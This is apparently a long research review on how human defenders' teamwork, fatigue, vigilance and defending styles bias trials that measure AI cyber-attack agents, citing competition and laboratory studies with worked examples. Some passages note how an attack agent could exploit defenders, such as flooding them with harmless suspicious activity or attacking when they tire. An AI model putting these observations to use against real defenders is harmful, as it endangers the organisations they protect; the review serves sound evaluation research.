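Competitions provide more realistic evidence about teamwork, but with far fewer teams. In 2016, researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory studied the Mid-Atlantic regional final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The students wore badges with infrared sensors that recorded how often and how long they faced one another. Defense One's *In cyber defense, sometimes communication is overrated* (2018) reports that face-to-face contact strongly predicted worse results, while effective leadership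 and specialised roles were associated with better ones. Norbou Buchler, who led the research, said in *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018) that successful teams don't need to discuss every detail because "they already know what to do".

The full results in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) are less tidy than those headlines, because they differ by task. Teams with less face-to-face contact were better at keeping services running and reporting incidents, but teams with more contact did better on urgent business tasks. Leadership that gave directions was associated with good incident reports, and leadership that sought consensus with good work on business tasks.

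Buchler and colleagues studied the same competition again in 2017, when eight teams of eight students took part. An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on 13 items, and the students reported their skills, roles and years of competing. The table shows how many standard deviations a team's score changed, on average, with an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor. According to the statistical model, each range in brackets has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

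| Score | Collaboration | Years of experience | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping services running | 0.65 (−0.21 to 1.54) | 0.67 (−0.36 to 1.69) | 0.95 (0.52 to 1.40) |
| Business tasks | 0.74 (−0.04 to 1.53) | 0.66 (−0.39 to 1.67) | 0.81 (0.00 to 1.61) |
| Resisting the red team | −0.52 (−1.51 to 0.45) | −0.12 (−1.47 to 1.27) | −0.29 (−1.61 to 1.02) |
| Reporting incidents | 0.29 (−0.82 to 1.38) | 0.56 (−0.60 to 1.71) | 0.06 (−1.31 to 1.42) |

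(The published table has −0.52 where this one has 0.52. That must be a misprint, since the model put less than 1% of the probability at or below zero.)

The only clear predictor was the number of roles, which predicted how well teams kept services running. The last two scores matter most in a trial of attack agents, but for those every range includes both large benefits and large harms. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about which teams are good at stopping intruders.

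The study also provides little evidence about leadership. The observers' ratings of leadership and collaboration had a correlation of 0.95, so Buchler and colleagues dropped leadership from the analysis. Perhaps good leaders produce good collaboration, or perhaps observers who liked a team gave it high marks for everything.

The number of roles is also a doubtful measure of specialisation, because a team in which everybody can do several jobs would score highly on it. Buchler and colleagues describe the best teams as having "multiple overlapping roles". They also sorted the teams by skill into novice, proficient and expert groups. The teams are numbered from lowest overall score to highest, so team 2, one of the three expert teams, came seventh out of eight. Team 7, which came second, is not in any group.

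Laboratory studies have also produced conflicting results on specialisation. Bradbury describes an experiment in which teams with separate roles did better than groups with identical roles on difficult alerts, and equally well on easy ones. Cooke and colleagues cite a study in which teams that shared all responsibilities beat teams that divided them. Both results could be right, because separate roles help when a problem needs special knowledge and overlapping roles help when one person is overloaded or misses something.

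Skill may explain both why good teams talk less and why they succeed. If skill has a correlation of 0.7 with a team's score and −0.7 with the amount of talk, and talk itself has no effect on the score, talk and score will still have a correlation of 0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49. Buchler's explanation, that successful teams already know what to do, fits this account. If so, telling a weak team to be quiet would not raise its score and might prevent it from learning. Trouble also makes people talk. If the mail server goes down, three people will gather around one screen, and their badges will record a burst of contact just as the team loses points.

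The same problem affects other research on exercises. *The Influence of Team Workload Demands During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2021), a study of Norwegian cadets, cites earlier work in which communication and coordination were associated with better performance, and emotional support with worse. Emotional support probably did not cause the worse performance, since teams that are losing probably need more of it.

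An experiment avoids this problem if it changes only how people communicate. *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity* (Ask, Kullman and colleagues, 2023) partly met this condition in a study of 22 Norwegian cyber cadets working in pairs. Six pairs wore headsets that displayed a network as a three-dimensional structure they could walk through. Five pairs used ordinary software with a flat diagram, plus a paper map. One member of each pair learned the layout and explained it to the other, and then they looked together for the five attacking machines with the most traffic.

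Cadets with headsets correctly named an average of 4.0 of the five machines, compared with 0.9 for cadets without them. The type of display accounted for about 59% of the variance in the ranked results. The headset pairs also checked each other's understanding more often, interrupted or ignored each other less, and spent less time discussing how much of the task was left.

The details suggest that better communication did not lead to better detection. The machines that the headset group correctly named had an average total of 48,583 connections, against 57 for the other cadets. The other cadets had therefore missed the busiest machines almost completely, which looks like difficulty with the software rather than with each other. Pairs who can't find the answer will naturally talk more about their progress. One observer also scored nearly all the headset pairs and another nearly all the rest,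 so some of the difference in communication may be a difference between observers. Because partners worked together and shared notes, there were 11 independent results, not 22.

Better awareness did not change the cadets' decisions. When asked to choose one of four responses, 20 of the 22 chose to start investigating selected machines, including all ten who had used the flat diagram. A single multiple-choice question is a crude test of decision-making, but the result suggests that one team can understand an attack much better than another and still respond in the same way.

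### Teams assembled for a trial

Trial organisers may have to recruit defenders from several employers who first meet on the morning of the trial. Buchler and colleagues use a well-known theory in which teams develop in four stages. Members first find out what the others can do ("forming"), then argue over how to work ("storming"), agree on a method ("norming") and finally become efficient at it ("performing"). A SOC whose staff have worked together for years may have reached the last stage, while a team assembled for a two-day trial could spend much of its time in the first two.

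Using strangers as defenders in a trial is partly realistic. Balkan (2025) notes in a master's thesis from Tallinn, *Vahejuhtumitele reageerimiseks töömeeskondade loomine*, that organisations often assemble incident response teams from people with little history of working together. But the SOC that first notices the attack is usually a standing team, so a trial that uses strangers for both detection and response will probably underestimate how well an established organisation would detect the agent.

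Rajivan's recruits were much less expert than a trial's defenders would be, but both groups would have just met. If the professionals behave the same way, they will mostly discuss alerts that several of them have already seen. Organisers could counteract this by giving everyone a list of who watches which systems and who may isolate a machine, and by regularly asking each person for anything that only they have noticed. Buchler and colleagues suggest that a leader who assigns tasks directly might compensate when members don't know one another's skills, although they have not tested this. Organisers would have to give every team the same help so that it doesn't become another difference between them.

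New teams also change quickly. If agent A attacks on the first morning and agent B on the second afternoon, B faces a team that has had a day and a half to learn what each member knows. A few practice attacks before the scored runs would reduce A's advantage, and existing teams that stay together for the trial should need fewer.

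## How defenders decline over long exercises

Defenders learn during a trial, but they also tire. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, so a typical run that started at 9 a.m. would end after midnight. The agent would work as well in the last hour as in the first, but a team on duty all day would probably get worse. The size of that decline is hard to estimate because most experiments on attention last an hour or less.

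### Four meanings of "fatigue"

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss submarines after about half an hour at the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having observers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and notice when it jumped two steps at once. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that detections fell by 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that the decline then slowed.

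*Mental workload* is how much effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six things, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A high rating does not show that a defender is getting worse, because a task can demand a lot of effort from the start without performance falling.

Sleep loss builds up over days. Hemmerich and colleagues report that it worsens the vigilance decrement, especially in demanding tasks, and that attention varies with the time of day. Researchers can ignore sleep loss in a trial that lasts one afternoon, but not in one with overnight runs.

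Burnout develops over months, so a two-day trial cannot cause it, but defenders may bring it from their jobs. Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* reports that the US Air Force found shift work, changes of shift and long hours contributed to burnout among its cyber warfare operators. Burnout would weaken defenders against every agent they faced, whereas the vigilance decrement, workload and sleep loss can make the same defender weaker against one agent than another.

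### Why attention falls when attacks are rare

Psychologists have two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. One is that each judgement uses some of a limited supply of attention, which only rest restores. The other is that monotonous work doesn't stimulate people enough, so their attention drifts even though they could still do the task well.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a SOC, where attacks are rare but alerts may be common. If attention runs out, analysts should tire faster when they judge more alerts or harder ones. An analyst with a thousand harmless alerts would tire quickly, while one on a quiet network would stay fresh. If boredom is the problem, the analyst on the quiet network would be more likely to miss an attack, and would need more interesting work rather than rest.

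Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the explanations in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* by telling some students how well they were doing. Feedback might make people try harder throughout, but it gives them no rest, so it should not stop a decline that is caused by exhaustion. The students watched for a zero among letters that flashed up for 40 milliseconds, with a ten-second pause between blocks.

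In the first experiment, 595 students spent nine minutes telling zeros from letters. Those without feedback got worse, by an average of 0.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Those with feedback ended about as well as they had started, partly because they improved after the first block. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, performance fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it. Exhaustion alone does not easily explain these two results. In a third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback made no difference, which suggests that its benefit depends on who is doing the task.

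Other evidence is just as divided. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites experiments in which performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, as expected if exhaustion is the cause, and one in which people who reported more mindlessness did worse when targets were rare, as expected if boredom is. Both mechanisms may operate, with performance declining least at some intermediate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found this pattern and another that failed to reproduce it.

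Defenders can also detect fewer attacks because attacks are rare, even if their performance doesn't decline over time. In *Hacking The Human*, people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Accuracy was lower when attacks were rarer. A cyber range with few harmless events therefore makes detection easier, partly because attacks are a larger share of what the defenders see.

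### Detection during a simulated watch

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) contains the clearest measurement of a decline in a cyber task. Its 24 paid volunteers, recruited from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area, watched a list of network connections for 40 minutes. A new line appeared at the top 8 or 16 times a minute. A line counted as an attack if its address and port number matched an earlier line in the same column, and the volunteers had three seconds to respond by pressing a key. Attacks made up either 5% or 20% of new lines. Six people worked under each combination of update speed and attack frequency, and the table shows the percentage of attacks they detected.

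| Share of updates with an attack | Updates per minute | Minutes 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| 5% | 16 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 43.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 80.2 |
| 20% | 16 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Average | | 80.2 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 69.1 |

On average, detection was steady for half an hour and then fell by about 11 percentage points. Performance usually falls most at the beginning. Sawyer and colleagues suspect that their volunteers were motivated enough to delay the decline, and recommend 30-minute shifts for this kind of work.

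Display speed affected detection more than time on watch did. People detected 89% of attacks at the slow rate and 66% at the fast rate. In a pilot test, nobody could do the task properly at 24 updates a minute. A defender who has to judge twice as many events may therefore perform much worse from the start. An attack agent could exploit this by generating suspicious but harmless activity. Sawyer and colleagues point out that this would also make real attacks a smaller share of what defenders see.

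Neither explanation of the vigilance decrement fits the table well. The group with frequent attacks and fast updates had the most to do and gave the highest workload ratings (about 61 out of 100), but it was the only group that did not decline, which counts against simple exhaustion. Boredom should have hurt the group with rare attacks and slow updates the most, but the group with rare attacks and fast updates declined more. With six people in each group, these differences in decline were not statistically significant.

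People also declined unequally, which the averages don't show. In the group with rare attacks and slow updates, each person faced only four attacks every ten minutes. The published average and standard error for the last ten minutes fit only two sets of scores. Either one person missed all four attacks and nobody else missed more than one, or two people missed three each and the other four missed none. So the group's detection rate fell from 96% to 75% mostly because one or two people missed most or all of their attacks, while the others did about as well as before.

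The volunteers were not security analysts, but an earlier Air Force experiment by McIntire and colleagues used 20 military and civilian cyber defenders, who completed four 40-minute watches. They had to spot three memorised suspicious addresses and notice when a graph of traffic crossed a red line. According to Guidetti and colleagues, the defenders' detection began to decline in under 20 minutes. Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the result applies to modern SOCs, where analysts use several screens and consider alerts together rather than one at a time. They also suggest that the 40-minute test may have been a welcome rest for Air Force cyber defenders, who worked 10.5-hour days.

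### Whether working analysts decline within an hour

Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) built a more realistic test, the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, which they describe in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*. They tried it on 25 working and trainee analysts, who averaged about six years' experience. The analysts watched three screens at once. They looked for flickering icons on the left, which meant somebody had touched a decoy file, rated alerts from memory in the centre, and reported any address with too many alerts on the right.

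Each analyst did two one-hour versions of the task in random order. In one, the difficulty rose steadily. The flicker became harder to see, decoy alerts went from 8 to 16 a minute, and the analysts had to remember more addresses. In the other, the difficulty stayed at the hardest setting.

If the published slopes refer to the two-minute intervals in the analysis, the share of correct responses fell by about 27 percentage points over the hour when the difficulty rose, and increased by about 13 when the difficulty stayed at its maximum. Of the 25 analysts, between 21 and 24 declined in the version that got harder, depending on the method of counting, and 24 improved in the other.

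Guidetti and colleagues conclude that the task is a valid measure of vigilance, but the results don't show that analysts tire within an hour, because people do worse when a task gets harder, whether or not they are tired. The version with constant difficulty is a better test of the effect of time alone, and in that version the benefit of practice outweighed any loss of attention. Defenders in a trial on an unfamiliar range may therefore look worse at the beginning than an hour later.

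Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, also found little decline. They had 180 people imagine they were monitoring four servers and judge every 1.5 seconds whether the activity was malicious. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, the detection rate changed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A statistical model suggested that people's attention lapsed more often, on about 7% of judgements instead of 5%, but that they got better at the judgements they did pay attention to, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The researchers had previously found a decline within 12 minutes in a visual task, so the short watch may not fully explain the result.

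Even when detections fall, people may be needing more evidence before they respond rather than getting worse at recognising attacks, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. Sawyer's volunteers raised too few false alarms for anyone to distinguish between these two causes.

### How people feel after five hours

Evidence from longer periods covers how people feel, not how many attacks they notice. Dykstra and Paul designed the Cyber Operations Stress Survey, which uses short questionnaires before and after an operation, for real work. At four US National Security Agency sites, 126 people completed 361 surveys. Their operations lasted 5.1 hours on average (standard deviation 2 hours).

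Dykstra and Paul report that average fatigue rose from 6.2 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale, and frustration from 6.6 to 9.0, increases of 16% and 12% of the full scale. In a talk on the same data, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, they added that both began to compound after about five hours. But the length of an operation explained no more than 13% of the variation in either increase. The rest reflects differences between people, between operations, and in how people use a rating scale.

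The participants carried out "tactical" operations, which use hacking tools to achieve a particular effect on a network and depend on speed and precision. Their work was more like a red team's than a SOC's, and Dykstra and Paul note that defenders usually face less time pressure. The survey is therefore better evidence of fatigue in human attackers than in defenders. Defenders benefit when a human attacker tires, but they lose that advantage when the attacker is an AI agent.

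Paul and Dykstra found that people did not rate their own success lower after longer operations, and concluded that operators "always pull through with performance". This is weak evidence that fatigue is harmless, because a defender who overlooks an intruder has no reason to rate themselves poorly, whereas an operator usually knows whether an operation achieved its goal.

### Whether some people decline faster than others

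Organisers would benefit from knowing whose performance drops quickly, but individual decline is hard to measure. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports an experiment in which average performance fell from the first block to the third, yet between a third and two thirds of the participants improved. Some students in Robison's first experiment probably also improved despite the average decline. If the changes in the group without feedback followed a bell curve, about 27% of that group improved.

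Some of this variety must be luck. A person who misses two easy targets early on by chance will seem to improve later. Robison and colleagues found that a model in which everybody declined at the same rate sometimes fitted their data about as well as one with individual rates. But luck is a poor explanation for the one or two volunteers in Sawyer's experiment who missed nearly everything at the end while most of their group missed almost nothing. Perhaps most people decline by similar, modest amounts and a few suddenly stop paying attention. A defending team could cope with a modest decline more easily than a sudden lapse, particularly if only one person is watching the part of the network under attack.

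### An attacker that does not tire

Suppose two identical attack agents each trigger one alert that could give them away. Agent A triggers its alert in the first ten minutes of a defender's watch, and agent B triggers its alert after 30 to 40 minutes. If the defenders decline as Sawyer's volunteers did on average, the results will be as follows.

| | Defender notices the alert | Agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
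| Agent A, minutes 0–10 | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Agent B, minutes 30–40 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

Agent B escapes detection 1.56 times as often as agent A, although the two differ only in when they were tested. The timing could even reverse a real difference. If A were stealthier, so that fresh defenders noticed only 75% of its alerts, it would escape detection 25% of the time and still look less dangerous than B.

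If A always attacked first, more runs would reduce the effect of chance but leave this problem in place, making the organisers more confident in the wrong answer. The comparison is fair only if both agents face defenders at the same points in a shift, which organisers can arrange by varying the schedule.

Fairness is harder to judge when the agents work at different speeds. If one agent reaches the file server after 20 minutes and the other after ten hours, the slower agent will face a more tired team even if both started at nine o'clock. The slower agent has arguably earned this advantage if a real intruder would also face tired defenders, but a large company would have changed shifts by then. A trial that keeps the same people on duty for 15 hours therefore gives slow agents an advantage they would not have against a well-staffed SOC.

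Organisers also can't assume that a later run favours the attacker. The WACDT analysts improved over an hour of constant difficulty, and a defender who has already seen one agent may recognise the next one's methods. Fatigue and learning have opposite effects on the result, and nobody has measured which is stronger over a full day of defence against AI agents.

The size of the effect in the example is also uncertain, because it comes from 24 volunteers. Extrapolating it to longer watches would be a mistake, because if detection kept falling by 11 percentage points every ten minutes, the defenders would notice nothing after less than two hours.

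### Investigation, breaks and handovers

Real defenders investigate alerts rather than just watching a list and pressing a key, and they usually decide how long to spend on each one. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better when they controlled the pace, and others in which extra steps made the task more engaging and improved performance. They also cite a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, in which people did not get worse at recognising signs of cancer over time.

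The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement arises largely because experiments force people to watch something dull. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Both views are compatible with attention in a SOC varying by task. An analyst who is tracking an intruder from machine to machine will probably stay alert for hours, but one who has seen only harmless alerts for hours may not. If so, time on duty matters most for the first detection, and defenders' fatigue helps a stealthy agent more than a noisy one they are already tracking.

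Breaks help at least partly. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, between half and two thirds of the participants improved after a break. But Robison's ten-second pauses did not prevent a decline in the students without feedback. In the worked example, bringing in a fresh analyst every 30 minutes could remove the effect. Average detection stayed between 80% and 81% for the first half hour, so agents A and B would face almost the same chance of detection whenever they acted.

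But a run of 15.4 hours would then need 30 handovers, and information could be lost at each one. If analysts had changed places at 10:20 in the invented intrusion, one would have seen the alert about the stolen password and the other would have seen the login to the file server. Rajivan's teams often left out such clues even with 25 minutes to talk. An outgoing analyst with two minutes will probably pass on the alerts that look serious and leave out the one that only seemed odd.

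## How defending styles favour some attackers over others

Two equally skilled, well-rested defenders can respond differently to the same intrusion. In the invented intrusion, the analyst isolated the laptop five minutes after opening the alert. A colleague might have left it connected for an hour to see where else the intruder would go. Waiting would work well against a slow intruder who holds several machines, but badly against a fast one. Habits like these make up a defender's *style*, and they can determine which of two attack agents looks more dangerous.

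### Four choices

Defenders who take over an unfamiliar network can start by hardening it, for example by changing default passwords and closing unused services, or they can start by watching it to learn what normal activity looks like. Hardening should hinder a direct attacker most, since it may block the only route that attacker planned to use, while a wandering attacker will try others. But a wandering attacker also leaves more traces, which helps a defender who has been watching. A fast attacker may finish before that defender has learned enough. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019), a mathematical analysis, similarly concludes that a defender can't spend too long learning about an attack, and that the attacker needs only one method that the defender is too slow to learn or react to.

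Defenders also choose between following alerts and hunting for intruders that the software has missed. Following alerts works against noisy agents but fails completely against one that raises no alerts. Hunting can find the quiet agent, but alerts pile up in the meantime, which helps a fast, noisy one. Following alerts too eagerly is also risky. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulated an attacker who tried to build up a backlog of uninspected alerts. A patient inspection policy held up well, but a more aggressive one used up its resources early, which let the attacker build a large backlog. These policies were automated, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it happens to human teams.

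Once defenders have found an intruder on a machine, they can isolate the machine at once or observe the intruder first. Quick isolation is the right response to an agent that is about to spread to a second machine. If a quiet agent already holds three machines, isolating one leaves it with two and may alert it, whereas observation could reveal all three. Some defenders also lead the intruder to a decoy. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) describes a wargame by Heckman in which a defence based on certificates failed to keep the attackers out, but a switch to a decoy system then made them waste time and resources. Because the decoy was used only after the break-in, the wargame didn't compare blocking with deception.

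Those attackers were human, and GrammaTech, a software security company, warns that tricks based on human psychology may work less well on automated agents. But the AI agents in *AgentCyberRange* did touch decoy machines. A defender who relies on decoys might therefore do well against some AI agents and badly against others.

The last choice is between protecting data and keeping services running. Disconnecting a server may save the files on it, but it also stops everybody's work. A defender who is reluctant to interrupt services gives a quiet data thief more time. One who shuts things down readily can be provoked into causing the disruption an attacker wants, as the red team did to the Claude agents in the student competition. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulator for such conflicts, aggressive attackers are easier to detect, and resetting a suspicious machine reduces productivity. In *Cybersecurity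 AI* (2025), a contest between AI agents, defence was more successful than attack, but not when the defenders had to keep their services available.

Most of these predictions come from reasoning about how attacks work. Few experiments have had people defend against more than one kind of attacker, and those use games much simpler than a cyber range.

### A direct attacker and a wandering one

For *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Twelve had more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field.

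Each player defended seven machines in three connected parts of a company's network. At every step they chose to monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove malicious software from a machine, or restore a machine from a backup. They lost points for each machine on which the attacker had administrator rights. The most important machine to protect was the "operational server", which ran the company's production.

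The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of two simulated attackers that followed fixed rules. "Beeline" starts with information about the network and heads straight for the operational server. "Meander" starts without that information and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. After two short practice games, each player faced their assigned attacker in seven games of 25 steps each.

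| Average per game | Beeline (direct) | Meander (wandering) |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56 | 35 |
| Standard deviation of points lost | 51 | 30 |
| Points lost by a defender who does nothing | 160 | 100 |
| Points lost, as a share of that maximum | 35% | 35% |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline did 60% more damage than Meander, a statistically significant difference. But Beeline can also do 60% more damage to a defender who does nothing, so as a share of the maximum, players did equally well against both. Raw points are better for judging which attacker is more dangerous, because an organisation has to pay for the actual damage, while percentages are better for judging how well the defenders coped.

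Players' losses also varied widely. The standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages, and the type of attacker accounted for only about 6% of the variance. Many players must therefore have lost less to the dangerous attacker than others lost to the mild one.

Losses to Beeline fell over the seven games, while losses to Meander did not change significantly. By the end, the two groups performed similarly. Prebot and colleagues think Beeline was easier to learn because it takes a short, consistent route, but the players facing it also lost more at first and so had more room to improve. Beeline would have ranked well ahead of Meander in a trial with inexperienced defenders, but there might have been little difference with practised ones. A very short trial would have shown no difference, because the two attackers behave almost identically for the first eight steps.

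To study defending style, the researchers sorted the players' actions into three groups. *Reactive* actions repair a machine the attacker has already taken, *proactive* actions stop the attacker's next move, and *passive* actions only gather information. On average, nearly half of all actions were passive, about a quarter were reactive, and 15% to 19% were proactive. The standard deviation of the proactive share was about 20 percentage points, so some players acted proactively much of the time and others hardly ever did.

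Players who acted more proactively lost fewer points (a correlation of 0.66). This is partly true by definition, because an action counted as proactive only if it worked, for example by preventing a machine from being compromised. Players who spent more of their actions on monitoring and analysing, which counted as passive, lost more points (a correlation of 0.45). This second result is more informative, because those actions counted as passive whatever happened next.

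Players with more security background did slightly worse than the others. They also used the "analyse" action more often, and Prebot and colleagues suggest that they focused on it too much. Investigating before acting is sensible in a SOC, because removing the wrong program interrupts somebody's work. But the game had no simulated ordinary users (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024, *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*), so acting on a hunch disturbed nobody. A range without realistic users could put experienced defenders at a similar disadvantage.

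### Attackers that make skill matter more or less

The choice of attacker can also change how much defenders differ. In *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017), 927 people played 100 rounds of a much simpler game. In each round, the defender decides whether to watch the network and the attacker decides whether to attack. The defender loses 2 points for watching when no attack comes, and 10 points if an attack comes when they aren't watching. If the defender is watching, an attack has a 65% chance of failing, which earns the defender 10 points, and a 35% chance of succeeding, which loses them 10. Watching during an attack therefore earns the defender 3 points on average.

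Players began with 200 points and faced one of three attackers. The "random" attacker attacked in half of the rounds. The "minimax" attacker, which used the safest strategy in game theory, attacked at random in 2 rounds out of 15. The "adaptive" attacker predicted the defender's next move from earlier moves and chose the best response to it.

| Attacker | Best expected final score | Players' average | Standard deviation |
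|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 156 | 125 |
| Adaptive | 395.5 | 132 | 87 |
| Minimax | 66.7 | 67 | 35 |

Players ended with the fewest points against the minimax attacker, but they could not have done better. The average result of each choice in a round is:

- Watching: (2/15 × 3) − (13/15 × 2) = −1.33 points.
- Not watching: −(2/15 × 10) = −1.33 points.

The defender's choices don't affect the expected score, so skilled and unskilled defenders would both expect to finish with about 67 points. The standard deviation of 35 must be due to luck.

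Against the random attacker, watching gains an average of half a point per round and not watching loses 5. Players watched in an average of 82% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Over 100 rounds, watching 19 percentage points more often adds 19 × 5.5 ≈ 105 points to the score, which is about 70% of the observed variance in final scores. Similar groups of players therefore differed little against one attacker but greatly against another. Organisers who measure the variance between defenders with one attack agent may learn little about how much defenders will differ against the next.

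The comparison between the random and adaptive attackers depended on what defenders knew. Players who saw a fixed number for the average value of watching during an attack finished with 159 points against the random attacker and 163 against the adaptive one. Others didn't know the chance that an attack would succeed despite their watching. Their scores against the random attacker were not significantly different, but their scores against the adaptive one fell to 107. An attacker that learns may therefore look much better than a crude one when defenders don't understand their tools, but no better when they do.

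This game is very different from work in a SOC. It took about five minutes, and the players chose between "option A" and "option B" without being told that the game was about security.

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, found that defenders were more likely than chance to repeat a choice that had just worked and less likely to repeat one that had just failed, a habit that an attacker could exploit. Eighty software and IT workers each played 40 rounds against an attacker that learned by trial and error. In each round, the player protected one of six machines and the attacker chose one to attack. After blocking an attack, players protected the same machine again 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the version of the game. After failing to block one, they did so only 8% to 13% of the time. A player choosing at random would protect the same machine again 17% of the time.

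An attacker that has just been blocked will succeed 64% to 73% of the time if it attacks the same machine again. If it picks one of the other five at random, and the players spread their remaining choices evenly, it will succeed 85% to 87% of the time. This style of defence therefore favours agents that switch targets after a block over those that try the same one again. Aref and colleagues relate the habit to theories about people's dislike of losses, but note that a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss would produce the same behaviour.

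The experiment also shows that an average can hide a change in the attacker. The attacker made about two thirds of its moves at random in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. Two automatic defenders did better than the people in rounds 11 to 20, but the people did better in the second half of the experiment. The gaps were small and the results overlapped, so a repeat could easily change the order.

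### Computer models of a defender's habits

With a model that predicts how a particular defender will act, organisers could estimate how well they would do against an agent that defender has never faced. The most developed approach is *instance-based learning*, the theory that people judge a new situation by remembering similar ones and how they turned out.

In *Cyber Situation Awareness*, Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez applied it to a simulated analyst who sees 25 network events, 8 of which belong to an attack. For each event, the model retrieves the memory with the highest "activation", which is greater for memories that are recent, often used and similar to the new event. If that memory is of a threat, the model adds one to a count. It declares an attack when the count reaches the analyst's "risk tolerance", which the researchers set at 2, 4 or 6.

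An analyst with a tolerance of 6 can overlook at most two of the eight threats and still declare an attack, while one with a tolerance of 2 can overlook up to six. If a quieter agent needed only five suspicious events to reach its goal, the analyst with a tolerance of 6 would never respond unless they also mistook a harmless event for a threat. The analyst with a tolerance of 2 might respond after the second event, but a tolerance that low usually leads to more false alarms.

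The same three researchers later compared "impatient" attacks, where the threats come early, with "patient" ones, where they come late. According to *Improving cyber attack detection through computer modeling* (2012), a press release on that work, experienced simulated analysts with a low tolerance for risk were less accurate against patient attacks, because the memories that would have identified the threats were harder to retrieve by the time the threats arrived. This is a model's prediction, and a human analyst with a written log of suspicious events might not have the problem.

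Du and colleagues compared a more advanced model with human results by having 40 simulated defenders play 2,000 games against each attacker from the interactive defence game. Like the human defenders, the simulated ones lost more to Beeline at first and then improved more against it, but the humans learned more efficiently.

This agreement concerns averages, not individual players. If half the players always isolate a suspicious machine and half never do, a model that isolates it half the time will match the average but none of the players. Du and colleagues left it to future research to predict individual choices with *model tracing*, in which the model is given a person's actual experiences and then predicts their next move. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes an experiment that used this method on people playing attackers, with 40 participants facing each of four computer defenders.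 Two of the defenders traced the individual attacker's choices, and the other two followed strategies from game theory. Tracing a defender in a real SOC would be harder, because an analyst has far more options than a player in a game.

### When the ranking depends on who defends

In this invented example, two attack agents face two kinds of defender. "Quick isolators" cut off any machine with a serious alert, and "hunters" spend most of their time looking for intruders who have raised no alerts. The table shows how often each agent reaches its objective.

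| | Fast agent | Quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Against quick isolators | 20% | 60% |
| Against hunters | 55% | 30% |

The two styles are about equally effective overall. If each agent makes half of the attacks, 40% succeed against isolators and 42.5% against hunters. The agents are also fairly close. Against equal numbers of isolators and hunters, the fast agent succeeds 37.5% of the time on average and the quiet agent 45%.

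These averages are poor predictors of the result of any one pairing. The overall success rate is 41.25%. The fast agent averages 3.75 points below that, and attackers facing isolators average 1.25 points below it. Adding these effects gives a predicted success rate of 36.25% for the fast agent against isolators, but its actual rate is 20%. This 16.25-point difference is the attacker–defender interaction for the pairing. Each of the other three pairings also differs from its prediction by 16.25 points, far more than the agents or the styles differ on average.

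Now suppose that one organisation tests both agents on a panel in which 70% of the defenders are isolators, and another uses a panel with 30%. For the first panel, the fast agent's success rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 55% = 30.5%. The full results are:

| Panel | Fast agent | Quiet agent | More dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% isolators, 30% hunters | 30.5% | 51% | Quiet |
| 30% isolators, 70% hunters | 44.5% | 39% | Fast |

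Both organisations have done their sums correctly and neither was unlucky, yet they disagree about which agent is more dangerous. If s is the share of isolators, the agents tie when

55 − 35s = 30 + 30s,

so s = 25/65, or about 38%. The quiet agent wins on any panel with more isolators than this, and the fast agent on any panel with fewer.

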